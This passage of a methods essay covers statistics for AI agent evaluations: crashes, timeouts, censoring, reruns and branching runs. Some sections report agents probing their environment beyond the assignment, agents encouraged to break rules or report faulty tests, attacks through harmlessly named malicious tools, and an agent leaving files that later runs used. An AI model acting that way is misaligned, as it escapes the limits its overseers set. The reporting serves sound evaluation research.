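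A timeout also means little if the task can't be finished within the limit. The study found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, eight of which had environment problems such as too little memory. Its remedy is a "feasibility floor", which requires a known correct solution to run reliably with at least 1.5 times the resources it needs. On one task, training an image classifier, the pass rate rose from 5% to 69% after the repairs, though these also corrected the instructions and tests.

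Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource allocations on the same cloud service, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Scores were six percentage points higher with the largest allocation than with the smallest, a difference that *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports as statistically significant (p < 0.01). Extra resources up to about three times the specified amount mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, they helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

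No particular amount of memory separates crashes caused by the machine from crashes caused by the agent. If two companies publish scores three points apart and don't state the computing resources they used, the difference may come entirely from their machines.

### Excluding crashes or counting every launch

Infrastructure failures may have nothing to do with the model, which is the argument for excluding them. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave models chemistry questions and tools for looking up the answers. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b answered 52% of the questions correctly. But the server had often failed to recognise the model's tool calls and returned them as plain text, which ended the run. In the runs that the server handled correctly, the model scored 97%. The 52% would badly mislead anyone using the same model on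 a better server.

However, the 97% may be a little too high. The fault occurred when the model requested several lookups at once, so it probably removed mostly questions that need several, which tend to be harder. A larger model in the same family scored 99.6% on the full set, so the true figure is unlikely to be much lower than 97%. Few evaluators have a comparison like this.

The argument for counting every launch is that crashes affect users too. Counting every launch also leaves the evaluator less discretion. An evaluator who can reclassify a failure as an infrastructure problem can raise a score without improving the agent, even when acting in good faith.

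The choice can reverse a ranking:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs launched | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes | 5 | 25 |
| Successes | 57 | 48 |
| Success rate, all launched runs | 57% | 48% |
| Success rate, crashes excluded | 60% | 64% |

A is the better choice for a company that will run the agents on this infrastructure. Without crashes, B might solve more tasks, depending on how its 25 lost runs would have gone. If three of A's five lost runs (60%) had succeeded, A would have solved 60 tasks. B would beat that only if more than 12 of its 25 lost runs (48%) had succeeded. That is plausible if the crashes were random, since B succeeded in 64% of its other runs, but not if they happened mainly on the hardest tasks.

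### When a crash is the agent's doing

Crash counts can help to show what caused the crashes. If the evaluator launched both agents' runs in random order on the same machines, outside faults should affect them about equally often. A split of 25 crashes to 5 would almost never arise by chance, so something specific to B must be causing crashes. It could be B's behaviour, its harness or the company that hosts its model. Only a fault at the hosting company would justify leaving the crashes out of a comparison between the agents.

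*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on network and server administration, retries a run without scoring it if setup fails before the agent can act. It counts every run after the agent has started, so that the agent "cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". If the agent leaves the environment too damaged to check, it gets zero. Retrying setup failures is safe because the agent hasn't done anything yet. But an outage in the middle of a run could count against an agent that did nothing wrong, and each configuration has only 36 attempts.

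Other benchmarks treat failed runs differently depending on the cause. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, counts running out of memory, timing out and producing incorrect output as the agent's failures. It gives no score to runs that end because the model's provider stopped responding. This seems fairer than going by time, though a memory crash is clearly the agent's fault only if the task allowed enough memory.

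Some failures have no single cause. In the arithmetic part of the study by Adeniji and colleagues, 340 of 1,000 runs by one Mistral model ended in a server error. In 322 of them, the model had replied in prose when the harness required a tool call. Adeniji and colleagues attribute the errors to the combination of harness and server and exclude them, which gives the model an accuracy of 87%. A stricter evaluator could count them as failures to follow the required format, which would lower the accuracy to 57%.

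Whether excluding the errors does harm depends on the estimand. One of the study's analyses compared runs in which the calculator's first result was correct with runs in which it was deliberately corrupted. Since 94% of the errors came before any tool returned a result, they could not have depended on whether that result was corrupted. Leaving them out is therefore fairly safe for that comparison, even if it makes the model's overall accuracy look too high.

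Exclusion rules can also remove runs in which an agent gave up. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, left 36 runs unscored, 34 because harness problems stopped them and two because Claude Opus 5 refused to continue. The benchmark also keeps only runs of at least eight steps. If an agent gave up after five steps, that run would be dropped and the agent's success rate would rise. This survivorship condition did not bias the results here, since all the excluded runs lacked a score anyway, but it could easily do so in another test.

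### What reruns can and can't repair

Many benchmarks exclude infrastructure failures and score timeouts as failures. *SpecPath* (2026), a test of coding agents, does both, using a fixed sequence of checks to classify each run. Fixing the sequence prevents evaluators from finding a reason to exclude a run after seeing a disappointing result. *SpecPath* reports the excluded runs as attrition and counts an empty answer as a failure, even if it looks uninformative.

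Some evaluators, including METR, rerun the runs they lose. *Accelerate Bench* needed 768 scored runs from its eight main agents, three for each agent on each of 32 tasks. It set aside 427 other runs, including 215 that failed because of the model provider and 108 that the infrastructure cancelled, and replaced each with a new run or a continuation of the interrupted one.

Rerunning crashed runs until they finish restores the planned mix of tasks. In the original 100-run log, where most crashes happened on long tasks, this would lower the expected success rate from 50% to about 48%.

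Within a single task, though, rerunning crashed runs biases the score in the same way as excluding them. Suppose an agent loads all the data into memory in half of its runs and reads it in pieces in the other half. Loading all the data succeeds 80% of the time on a reliable machine, but on the test machine it crashes half the time. Reading in pieces never causes a crash and succeeds 40% of the time. On a reliable machine the agent would succeed 60% of the time. If the evaluator reruns the task after every crash until a run finishes, only a third of the scored runs will have loaded all the data, and the success rate will be 53%. UK AISI warns of such "distribution shift" beside the retry option in Inspect, which also records the error that caused each retry.

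Repeated runs can also bias scores because an agent's results vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. An agent's score from one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible.

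Publishing the best of three full benchmark runs would raise the score by about 1.3 points on average if the standard deviation between runs were 1.5 points. Choosing the best of three attempts on each task would raise it far more. An agent that solves every task half the time would score 87.5% instead of 50%. The best-of-three score is a legitimate measure for someone who can make three attempts and recognise the right one, but it isn't comparable with another agent's average.

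*Async-RBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks whose results arrive later, reruns an attempt only after a documented infrastructure fault, keeps the same settings, and never chooses the best of several valid attempts. *Accelerate Bench* had 65 more valid runs than it needed and used the three most recent in each group. Selecting runs by recency seems neutral, provided nobody launched the newer runs because the earlier results looked wrong.

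### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can also avoid guessing how the lost runs would have gone. Suppose n runs started, s succeeded and m have unknown outcomes. If all the unknown runs would have failed, the success rate is s/n, and if all would have succeeded, it is (s + m)/n. The rate with no run lost must therefore lie in the range

s/n ≤ success rate ≤ (s + m)/n

The width of the range is m/n, the share of runs with unknown outcomes. Launching more runs doesn't narrow it if the same share keeps crashing. The range covers only the uncertainty from missing outcomes and doesn't include the usual sampling error.

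| Runs | Successes | Unknown outcomes | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-run log, with crashes unknown | 40 | 20 | 40% to 60% |
| 100-run log, with crashes and timeouts unknown | 40 | 50 | 40% to 90% |
| Agent A | 57 | 5 | 57% to 62% |
| Agent B | 48 | 25 | 48% to 73% |

The second row shows how often the agent would succeed with unlimited time. Only ten of the 100 runs have certainly failed, so the log provides very little information about this rate. The ranges for A and B overlap, so determining which agent is better requires an assumption about B's crashes.

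The ranges narrow a lot under the modest assumption that crashed runs would have succeeded no more often than scored runs. The upper limit then falls to the success rate among scored runs, so the range is 40% to 50% for the first row, 57% to 60% for A and 48% to 64% for B. Either A or B could still rank higher, but B can no longer be far ahead.

These bounds show when missing runs matter. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents with tools fail, reports scores for 2,062 of the 2,073 runs planned for its additional experiments. The missing 11 could change an overall success rate by only half a percentage point. According to Epoch AI, infrastructure problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. The possible scores on the full set therefore span 4.6 points, more than many differences between leading models. If an agent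 lost 27% of its runs, the average for Terminal-Bench, and passed 60% of the rest, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 71%.

The share of missing runs can also differ between the two sides of a comparison. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents fall for more attacks when a malicious tool has a harmless name, such as "DNSConfiguration" instead of "DNSPoisoning". With Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.1% of runs failed to execute with the original names and 5.9% with the neutral ones. The paper therefore reports the effect under three rules, shown in the first three rows of the table. The last two rows follow from the same counts.

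| Treatment of failed runs | Attacks that succeed, original names | Attacks that succeed, neutral names | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 20.8% | 34.1% | 13.2 |
| All counted as no attack | 20.0% | 32.0% | 12.0 |
| All counted as attacks | 24.1% | 38.0% | 13.9 |
| Attacks with original names only | 24.1% | 32.0% | 8.0 |
| Attacks with neutral names only | 20.0% | 38.0% | 18.0 |

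Reporting three rules is much better than reporting one, but the three don't cover the worst case because each treats both groups alike. The full range is 8 to 18 points. Neutral names still come out as more dangerous under every assumption, so the finding holds up well.

In another experiment, Karamchandani and colleagues made the wording of the task more concrete, and 22.4% of runs failed. After excluding the failures, they estimated that successful attacks fell by about two points. The worst-case range is from a 10-point fall to a 17-point rise, so the experiment can't show even the direction of the effect.

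Missing runs can matter less than having too few tasks. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested their company's own assistant, Fo, with and without safety guardrails on 60 tasks designed to elicit actions its user never agreed to. Three runs per task should have produced 180 results for each version. Fo had ten violations in 172 scored runs with guardrails and 20 in 173 without them. Even if every missing run with guardrails had been a violation and none without them had, the version with guardrails would still have had fewer violations, 18 against 20. But the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so more tasks are needed to make the finding secure.

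### When a time limit is part of the task

A timeout can be a failure or an unknown outcome, depending on the claim being made. If a customer needs a report within four hours, an agent that would have finished in five has failed, and the time limit should be part of the estimand. The run is censored if a researcher stopped it after four hours only to save money.

The distinction matters especially in safety tests. Suppose an agent fails to break into a test network within four hours. If the test is meant to show whether an attacker could use the agent to break in, the time limit is usually irrelevant, because an attacker can let it run for a week. Scoring the timeout as a failure would understate the danger. The same score could be appropriate for a company deciding whether to pay for the agent as a security tester.

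The Terminal-Bench result shows that both readings can be correct. With GPT 5.4, Codex is better than Terminus-2 for someone who needs it to finish within the standard limit, but the two are about equally good for someone who can wait much longer. *Benchmarks as Software* calls a fixed budget "an arbitrary operating point" and recommends testing how results change with the budget. An evaluator can get most of this information from one set of long runs by logging when each task was solved and calculating the success rate at every shorter limit. This works only if the agents don't know the limit, because an agent that expects four hours may pace itself differently from one that expects 30 minutes.

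A time limit that is part of the task should measure something the customer cares about. Inspect's working-time limit is meant to exclude waiting, but UK AISI notes that with some providers it includes time spent retrying failed requests. Two agents with the same ten-minute limit may therefore have different amounts of time to work.

Dropping timed-out runs can inflate a model's score, even if their results are treated as unknown. In the arithmetic test by Adeniji and colleagues, Nvidia's nemotron-3-ultra was correct in 83.1% of all runs and in 95.3% of those that gave an answer. Of the runs that gave no answer, 79 reached the 50-step limit and 49 stopped without answering. To see whether the limit was the cause, the researchers ran 30 of the problems three times each under several limits. The model solved 75 of 90 with 25 steps, 75 with 50 steps and 79 with 150. More steps apparently wouldn't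 have helped in most of the unfinished runs, so 83% is a better estimate of the model's ability than 95%.

A single run of the same experiment could easily have been misleading. In the first round, the model solved only 21 of 30 problems at the 50-step limit, but it solved 27 in each of the two repeats. The gap between that first result and a better one under another limit would have looked like an effect of the step limit.

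### Scoring an agent's confidence in unfinished runs

Censoring also complicates tests of how well agents predict their own success. An agent can estimate at each step how likely it is to succeed in the end, and a person could take over when the estimate falls. Evaluators score these forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecast the best expected score when it equals the true probability of success.

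Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, extended this in May to runs that hit a limit. If a run finishes, its score is a weighted sum over its steps,

w₁·S(F₁, Y) + w₂·S(F₂, Y) + …

where Fₜ is the forecast at step t, wₜ is the weight of that step, S is the scoring rule and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a limit ends the run first, Y is unknown. Each term S(Fₜ, Y) then becomes

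q·S(Fₜ, 1) + (1 − q)·S(Fₜ, 0)

where q is the probability that the run would have succeeded if it had continued from the point where it stopped. The sum covers only the steps that took place.

The first of the method's two assumptions is that, for a given task, the cutoff time is independent of when the outcome would have become known. A fixed step limit satisfies this assumption. As Raghu and colleagues point out, a monitor that stops runs because they seem likely to fail violates it. A limit on clock time may also violate it when progress is counted in steps, because runs with slow commands get fewer steps, and slow commands can be a sign of trouble.

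The second assumption is that, among runs with the same logged history, those cut off would have been as likely to succeed as those that continued. This assumption fails if an operator stops a run because of something the log does not record. Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights have the same weakness.

Evaluators rarely know q, the probability that an unfinished run would have succeeded if it had continued. Raghu and colleagues tested their formula by restarting many copies of a run from the cutoff and counting how many succeeded, but this takes a lot of compute when runs last hours. To use less, they approximated q as zero, which scores every unfinished run as a failure.

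When unfinished runs count as failures, an agent can get a better forecasting score by understating its chance of eventual success. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of succeeding before the time limit, a 30% chance of succeeding only with more time, and a 30% chance of failing anyway. Its chance of eventual success is 70%. If the penalty is the squared error, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.33, while a forecast of 40% has one of 0.24.

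If the time limit is part of the task, a forecast of 40% is correct because it is the chance of succeeding in time. But the evaluator has to tell the agent to forecast success within the limit. Otherwise an agent that accurately predicts eventual success will look overconfident, most of all on long tasks, where limits cut off the most runs.

### Results that change after scoring

A run may finish before its result is final. Casheekar and Tangirala's August 2026 replay showed that the score of a delayed change can depend on when it is checked. They call a result final only if nothing that happens later can alter it. Evaluators can get a final result by waiting, or by cancelling the change and confirming the cancellation. When Casheekar and Tangirala did the latter for the 150 delayed changes, all 150 became definite failures.

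An evaluator can sometimes score a run before everything in it has finished. If a task requires an agent to deliver three of five messages, and three have arrived, the remaining two can't change the result. When pending changes could still alter the result, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend reporting the outcome as unresolved. The worst-case bounds can then count it among the other unknown outcomes.

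One run can also change the conditions for the next. In a second experiment, Casheekar and Tangirala ran pairs in which the first run requested a change to a service and the second started with a fresh task. When both used the same service, the first run's delayed change altered the second run's score in 150 of 200 pairs. Giving each run its own storage eliminated the problem, as did a confirmed reset between runs. The researchers designed the delays to cause this interference, so the result doesn't measure how common it is in real benchmarks. They do cite a real case from a UK AISI report, in which an agent left behind instructions and files that agents in later test runs found and used.

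Interference between runs makes repeated runs less informative than they look. Some benchmarks measure reliability by how often an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed in all of three independent attempts 12.5% of the time. If the second and third attempts reuse what the first left behind, the three should count as one, because that figure could be as high as 50% without the agent being any more reliable.

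Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and the web-browsing test WebArena. Eight clearly explained how they reset or deliberately kept the environment between runs. Six did not explain what happens to operations still in progress when a run ends, and only three gave full evidence that their runs were separate. The ten benchmarks are not a representative sample, and only one reviewer classified the documentation, but the missing documentation is relevant to any benchmark that repeats crashed runs.

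A crashed run may leave half-finished files, or a request that a shared service has not yet carried out. The rerun could then start with part of the work already done, or with a broken setup. Restoring the environment immediately may not be enough, because a pending operation can still change it after the reset. It is safer to wait until every pending operation has finished or been cancelled, then restore the starting state, check it, and launch the new run.

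## Following agents as a cohort and carrying the corrections over, November 2026

A benchmark normally gives every run a fresh start, so it can't show how an agent's habits change from one job to the next. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, followed the same agents through a series of tasks, as epidemiologists follow a cohort, a defined group of people observed from a common starting point. They modelled the design on the Nurses' Health Study, which enrolled American nurses in 1976 and linked smoking to later strokes. In their version, the agent corresponds to the nurse and the underlying model to her genes.

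### Two cohorts of agents

Both studies used the same nine models and gave every agent a notebook that carried its notes from one data-analysis task to the next. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Safety cohort | Reliability cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 200 agents, 18 tasks each | 106 agents, 20 tasks each |
| Behaviour | Curiosity, in 23% of tasks | Checking the data, in 76% of tasks |
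| Outcome | Probing, in 18% of tasks | Wrong or missing answer, in 30% of tasks |
| Odds ratio | 1.96 (1.08 to 3.55) | 0.82 (0.67 to 0.98) |
| Share of outcomes avoidable, if the link is causal | 25% (5% to 38%) | 7% (0% to 14%) |

Curiosity meant opening a file in the task folder that the task didn't need. The instructions listed the necessary files but neither encouraged nor forbade opening the others. Probing meant going beyond the assignment, for example by looking outside the folder, inspecting the machine or trying something the environment blocks. In the reliability cohort, checking meant looking at the data before deciding how to analyse them. The odds ratio for checking is per standard deviation of extra checking on earlier tasks.

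Jiang and Colditz measure how long an agent has worked by the number of tasks it has completed, because a fast model does more work in an hour than a slow one. Within a task, they count commands. In the safety cohort, each task is a new period at risk, which lasts from the first command until the agent probes or the task ends. An agent counts as exposed only after it opens an unneeded file in the current task. Agents that opened such files only in earlier tasks go into a separate group, like former smokers. The odds ratio of 1.96 compares agents that have already opened an unneeded file in the current task with agents that have never opened one.

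This coding avoids immortal time bias. If an analyst instead labelled each whole task by whether the agent was curious before any probing, a task where the agent probed at its second command would usually be labelled "not curious", because the agent had almost no chance to be curious first. Curiosity would then look safer than it is. The reliability cohort avoids this bias by using checking on earlier tasks to predict the answer on the next one.

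The causal reading is much less secure. An agent may open extra files and then search outside the folder because it can't find what it needs, and locking the extra files would not solve that problem. The analysis adjusts for the model, the task and the number of commands so far, but 90 of the 200 agents were never curious, and they may have differed from the others in ways the adjustments miss.

Agents were curious in 32% of the first six tasks and 19% of the last twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. Checking fell from 83% of the first ten tasks to 68% of the last ten. Every agent did the same tasks in the same order, so less tempting files in the later folders could explain these trends. Giving each agent the tasks in a random order would separate the effect of experience from that of task content.

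All 306 agents finished every task, so researchers never had to apply the protocols' rule of censoring an agent at its last completed task if a technical fault stops it. The cohorts therefore show that researchers can code a time-dependent exposure from agent logs, but they don't test corrections for dropout. If an agent crashed its machine while inspecting it, the rule would also exclude the task in which the agent probed.

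### A review tool that does nothing

A hypothetical example shows why the coding matters. An evaluator launches 1,000 runs of a ten-hour task, and each hour 10% of the remaining runs fail. A run that lasts all ten hours succeeds. After three hours, 729 runs are left, and about half of them (365) then use a review tool that has no effect.

| Analysis | Review-tool users | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
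| Success rate, grouped by whether the run ever used the tool | 175 of 365 (48%) | 174 of 635 (27%) |
| Failures per 100 run-hours, users' first three hours counted as tool time | 6.3 | 13.1 |
| Failures per 100 run-hours, those hours counted as time without the tool | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate from a landmark at hour three | 175 of 365 (48%) | 174 of 364 (48%) |

In the first row, the comparison group includes the 271 runs that failed before any run could use the tool. In the second row, the tool users' total also includes 1,095 run-hours in which none of them could have failed. Their 190 failures are then spread over 2,999 run-hours, while the other 461 failures fall in only 3,514, so a useless tool seems to halve the failure rate.

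Counting the 1,095 hours as time without the tool gives 190 failures in 1,904 run-hours with the tool and 461 in 4,609 without it, or 10 per 100 run-hours in both cases. The landmark analysis also gives the right answer, but for runs that have already lasted three hours. A customer launching a new run should expect a 35% chance of success with or without the tool.

Agents often run tests, write summaries or ask for a review late in a task, so an analyst working from real logs can easily produce a result like the first row by accident.

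### What each correction needs from agent logs

The medical corrections differ in what they assume, and in whether anyone has tried them on agents.

| Correction | Main assumption | Can agent logs support it? | Tried on agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | Groups are alike at the landmark | Timing yes, likeness only in part | Reasoning only |
| Time-dependent exposure | New users are like runs that have not yet used the tool | Same | Yes, in the safety cohort |
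| Target trial | Eligibility, assignment and follow-up start together | Yes, and evaluators can often run the trial | Yes with real randomisation, otherwise reasoning |
| Cloning and weighting | The records explain who left each strategy | In principle, better than medical records | Only where researchers set the probabilities |
| Survivor average causal effect | Some rule identifies who would survive either way | No, but often avoidable | Reasoning only |

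Agent logs suit landmark analysis because they give the time of every action. An analyst knows exactly which runs had used the tool by hour three, whereas a cancer doctor has to wait for a scan. The landmark time could be a fixed share of the budget, but not a milestone such as "the code first compiles", because runs reach it at different times and the weakest never reach it.

Time-dependent exposure can account for use at any hour, but the analyst has to decide how long an effect lasts. If a review helps for 20 minutes and the statistical model counts the exposure as permanent, the estimate will average that short benefit with hours of no effect. Separate categories for recent and past use, like those in the safety cohort, are a reasonable first attempt.

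Writing down a target trial matters most when the behaviour being studied takes time. Hansford and colleagues describe studies of colon cancer that grouped patients by how long they had taken chemotherapy. Short courses appeared to more than triple the hazard of death (hazard ratio 3.33). Cloning and weighting gave a hazard ratio of 0.96, the same as a randomised trial.

Grouping agent runs by how many tests the agent ran, or how long it spent planning, repeats this mistake. The evaluator could instead compare the instructions "plan for 30 minutes, then start" and "start at once", following each run from launch. A run that crashes after ten minutes of planning would stay in the planning group. Unlike a doctor working from old records, the evaluator can usually assign these instructions at random and run the trial.

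### Why an agent's choices are easier to weight

Weighting fails in medicine when a doctor acts on an impression that nobody wrote down, but an agent's choice depends on the text in its context. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats each action as a random draw given the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. A hidden server fault may affect whether the run succeeds, but it can't influence the decision to use a review tool until some sign of it appears in that text. If the log contains all of the text, it contains nearly everything that could confound the comparison.

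There are exceptions. Some providers keep a model's reasoning hidden, and the agent may carry it forward from one step to the next. A provider may also change the model during a run, which could alter its choices and ability.

An evaluator could measure the probability of a choice directly by restoring the context just before the decision and having the agent choose again 100 times. If the agent calls the tool in 30 of the 100 draws, a run that did call it gets a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Hospitals can't do this, because a doctor would remember the earlier attempts. Shah redraws decisions this way to find which step caused a failure. Using the draws to compute weights is an inference that still needs testing.

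The method would work poorly for long runs. If an agent has a 2% chance of using the tool at each of 200 steps, the probability that it never uses the tool is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%, so a run in which it never does would be weighted as 57 runs. Comparing use with non-use over only the next ten steps would keep the weights much smaller.

Analysts who can't redraw decisions have to reduce a log of several hundred thousand tokens to a few features. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, show that such summaries keep a lot of relevant information. Their predictions, based on an agent's actions and the environment's replies, ranked a successful run above a failed one on the same task up to 95% of the time. On a medical test the figure was about 78% for two of three models. Even a summary that predicts success well could omit something that affects both the outcome and the choice of tool.

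Gill and colleagues also used their predictor to stop training runs early, giving each stopped run its predicted result as a reward. With a strict threshold, 45% of runs on a customer-service benchmark would stop early, and 84% of those predictions would be right. In an evaluation, this kind of early stopping would be a severe form of informative censoring, because the decision to stop a run depends directly on its predicted outcome.

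One of their training setups forced four runs in every group of 16 to continue to the end, which suggests a remedy. Suppose an evaluator's controller flags 40 of 100 runs for stopping because it predicts they will fail, and the other 60 finish with 45 successes. The evaluator lets a random ten of the 40 continue, and two succeed. Each of the ten counts for four runs, so the estimate is 45 + 8 successes, or 53%. Dropping the 40 would give 75%, and counting them all as failures would give 45%. The same method would work for the monitor that stops risky runs, provided that the runs allowed to continue can do no harm outside a sandbox.

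### Grading work that a run never finished

Truncation by death affects agent tests when an outcome, such as the accuracy of a final report, exists only for finished runs. It is easier to handle with agents than with patients because a missing report has an obvious value to the customer, usually zero. The evaluator can therefore score every launched run on usefulness instead of comparing quality among the runs that finished. This probably measures what the customer wants to know, though it does not estimate the survivor average causal effect.

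Comparing survivors is also safe when the treatment can't affect who survives. *Beyond End-to-End Success* sends a security agent a helpful message at a chosen point in some runs and a placebo message in matched ones, and records separately whether each run reached that point. Both groups are treated the same until the message arrives, so leaving out the runs that never got that far doesn't favour either message.

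Branching from a saved state helps only partly in estimating the survivor average causal effect. An evaluator can continue the same run with and without the tool, but each continuation is partly random, so if both finish, that doesn't prove the run belongs to a fixed type that would finish either way. Twenty continuations of each kind would estimate the chance of finishing with the tool and the chance without it, but estimating the effect would still require a further assumption about how finishing with the tool relates to finishing without it.

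### Repeating a task and branching a run

Correct timing doesn't make runs that used a tool comparable with runs that didn't. Suppose 400 runs on easy tasks and 300 on hard ones are still going at a landmark. The easy runs succeed 70% of the time and the hard ones 20%, whatever the agent does. If 300 of the easy runs and 100 of the hard ones have used the tool, the runs that used it succeed 58% of the time and the others 37%.

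Comparing repeated runs of the same task removes this difference. Medicine can't do this because a patient can't go through the same illness again from the beginning. But runs of the same task still diverge over time. By hour three, one agent may have found the bug while another has broken the build, and the first may be more likely to ask for a review.

Branching removes that difference too. For the ten-hour task, an evaluator would:

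1. Save the files, the agent's context and any running processes of every run that is still going at hour three.
2. Restore two copies of each run.
3. Have the harness apply the review tool in one copy, chosen at random, and a neutral pause in the other.
4. Follow both copies to the end, and average the difference in success over the saved runs.

The pairs share everything that happened before hour three, so the evaluator doesn't need to record confounders. The result applies to runs that reach hour three. To predict the result for all launches, the evaluator multiplies it by the 73% of launches that get that far.

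In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed an agent to the same point in text-based household tasks, then let it continue, handed the task to an expert, or quit. Among states with a high predicted risk of failure, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. A high predicted risk is therefore a poor guide to whether expert help is worthwhile. Ordinary logs don't show which action would have been best, because they contain only the result of the one taken.

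Zhang and colleagues then trained a controller on the branch results and tested it on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when the controller asked for help. This controller handed over 35% of tasks, and 45% succeeded. A controller that reacted to predicted failure handed over more tasks (48%), but fewer succeeded (37%). The researchers kept a replay only if it matched the original step by step. Where replays often diverge, this rule would keep mostly predictable states, which is another form of survivorship bias.

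Even identical branches of a software agent's run can end differently. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) ran 53 matched pairs on 12 programming tasks to measure how much time a checkpoint saves an agent after a failure. The first checkpoint saved 100 seconds (95% interval 72 to 131), and a second one a step later saved no measurable time. They could not fix the model's random seed, so they repeated each comparison two or three times. For a single saved state, the noise in the second checkpoint's estimated value was about as large as the effect. One pair of branches from one run is therefore unreliable evidence. Shah likewise reports a distribution of outcomes from many reruns.

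Tools for saving runs are improving. *SPROUT* (2026), a training system for coding agents, saves the file system and the agent's context after every turn. It doesn't save memory, and it restarts the agent's tools when it restores a run, so a server that the agent had started would be gone. *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) also saves running processes and can make many copies of a run from one point. Neither can return an outside website to an earlier state or take back an email the agent has sent.

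### Randomising inside a run

Evaluators can also randomise a behaviour without saving anything. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) flipped a coin each time a customer-service agent proposed a tool call, to decide whether to send the call to a stronger model for review or let it go ahead. Each proposed call is then time zero for a small randomised trial, like the nested trials in medicine but without the bias that can arise when people choose the treatment.

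Later reviews complicate the analysis, because an early review can change how many calls follow and which of them get a review. To estimate the effect of one review with no others after it, Sawarni and colleagues used g-estimation, which works backwards from the last decision. At decision t the analyst replaces the outcome Y with

Y − (Aₜ₊₁·bₜ₊₁ + Aₜ₊₂·bₜ₊₂ + …)

where A is 1 for a reviewed call and 0 for any other, and b is the effect already estimated for that later review. Suppose each run has two calls and reviewing the second raises the chance of success by 10 points. The analyst subtracts 0.1 from the outcome of every run with a reviewed second call. Comparing runs with and without a review of the first call then gives the effect of reviewing the first alone.

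The coin flips make the comparison at each call fair, but g-estimation also assumes that the effect depends on the run's history in the way the analyst specified. Sawarni and colleagues checked this assumption by testing nine review policies directly, with 456 new runs each. Both methods showed a benefit for all nine, and the direct estimate fell inside g-estimation's confidence interval for eight. This is good evidence for the assumption in short customer-service tasks with one small model, GPT-5 nano. Runs that last for hours have many more decisions, so fewer runs will happen to follow any particular policy.

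Randomisation doesn't prevent survivorship bias in comparisons between stages of a run. In another experiment, researchers gave a coding agent either a neutral note or encouragement to break the rules after each failed attempt. The encouragement raised violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and 9.4 after the fifth. But a run ended when the agent succeeded, reported a faulty test or broke a rule, so the runs left after five failures were a different mixture from those left after one. Later notes could also dilute the effect of the first, and the confidence intervals, 0.6 to 6.1 and 2.9 to 15.9, overlap. The results therefore don't establish that agents become easier to persuade to break the rules as they run out of attempts. Branching a fresh sample of runs into versions with one and five attempts left would test this properly.

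Some behaviours lose their meaning when an evaluator assigns them. Jiang and Colditz point out that an agent told to be curious shows obedience, not curiosity. An evaluator can instead randomise the opportunity to be curious. Locking the unneeded files for a randomly chosen half of the agents would directly test the estimate that preventing curiosity would avoid a quarter of probing.

### Choosing a clock

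Unlike patients, agents don't all age at the same rate. Suppose two agents each fail once per ten million tokens, and one writes two million tokens an hour and the other one million. The faster agent fails twice as often per hour. If both need the same number of tokens for a task, they are equally reliable on it. If the slower agent needs half as many, it is the safer choice for a customer, despite having the same failure rate per token.

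Waiting can also make a useless tool look good. If runs have 20 failures in 200 hours of work, their failure rate is 10 per 100 hours. Adding 50 hours of waiting for a reviewer lowers the rate to 8, because an idle agent makes no mistakes. Measuring tokens or working time instead of clock time avoids this. Clock time is still the right measure for provider outages, which affect waiting and working runs alike, so a study of both kinds of failure may need both measures.

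Measuring time in tasks is sensible for an agent with a long working life, but it doesn't show what happens within a ten-hour job. The choice of clock also affects the corrections, since a landmark at three hours will keep different runs from one at three million tokens. These points rest on reasoning, though the disagreement among methods on the leukaemia data shows how much a wrong clock can change an answer.

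### Shared faults and changing models

Two hundred agents that share nine models, one server and one set of tasks provide less information than 200 independent patients would. Branches from the same saved run are even more alike. If an evaluator makes ten branches from each of 20 saved runs and outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 branches estimate the overall success rate only about as precisely as 36 independent runs. The formula is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of branches, m is the number from each run and ρ is the correlation. Adding saved runs would improve the estimate far more than adding branches to the same runs.

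Tran-Truong and Le (2026) describe a simple warning sign in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. If repeated runs all succeed much more often than independent runs would, the runs share something, perhaps an outage or just the difficulty of the task. Their method also models how runs move between states such as planning and retrying. A run cut off early contributes the moves it made but no ending, and they warn that heavy censoring can make the estimated chances of success and failure too low. They tested the method on simulated runs, with less than 10% censored in one of the studies, so it is untested on the losses common in real benchmarks.

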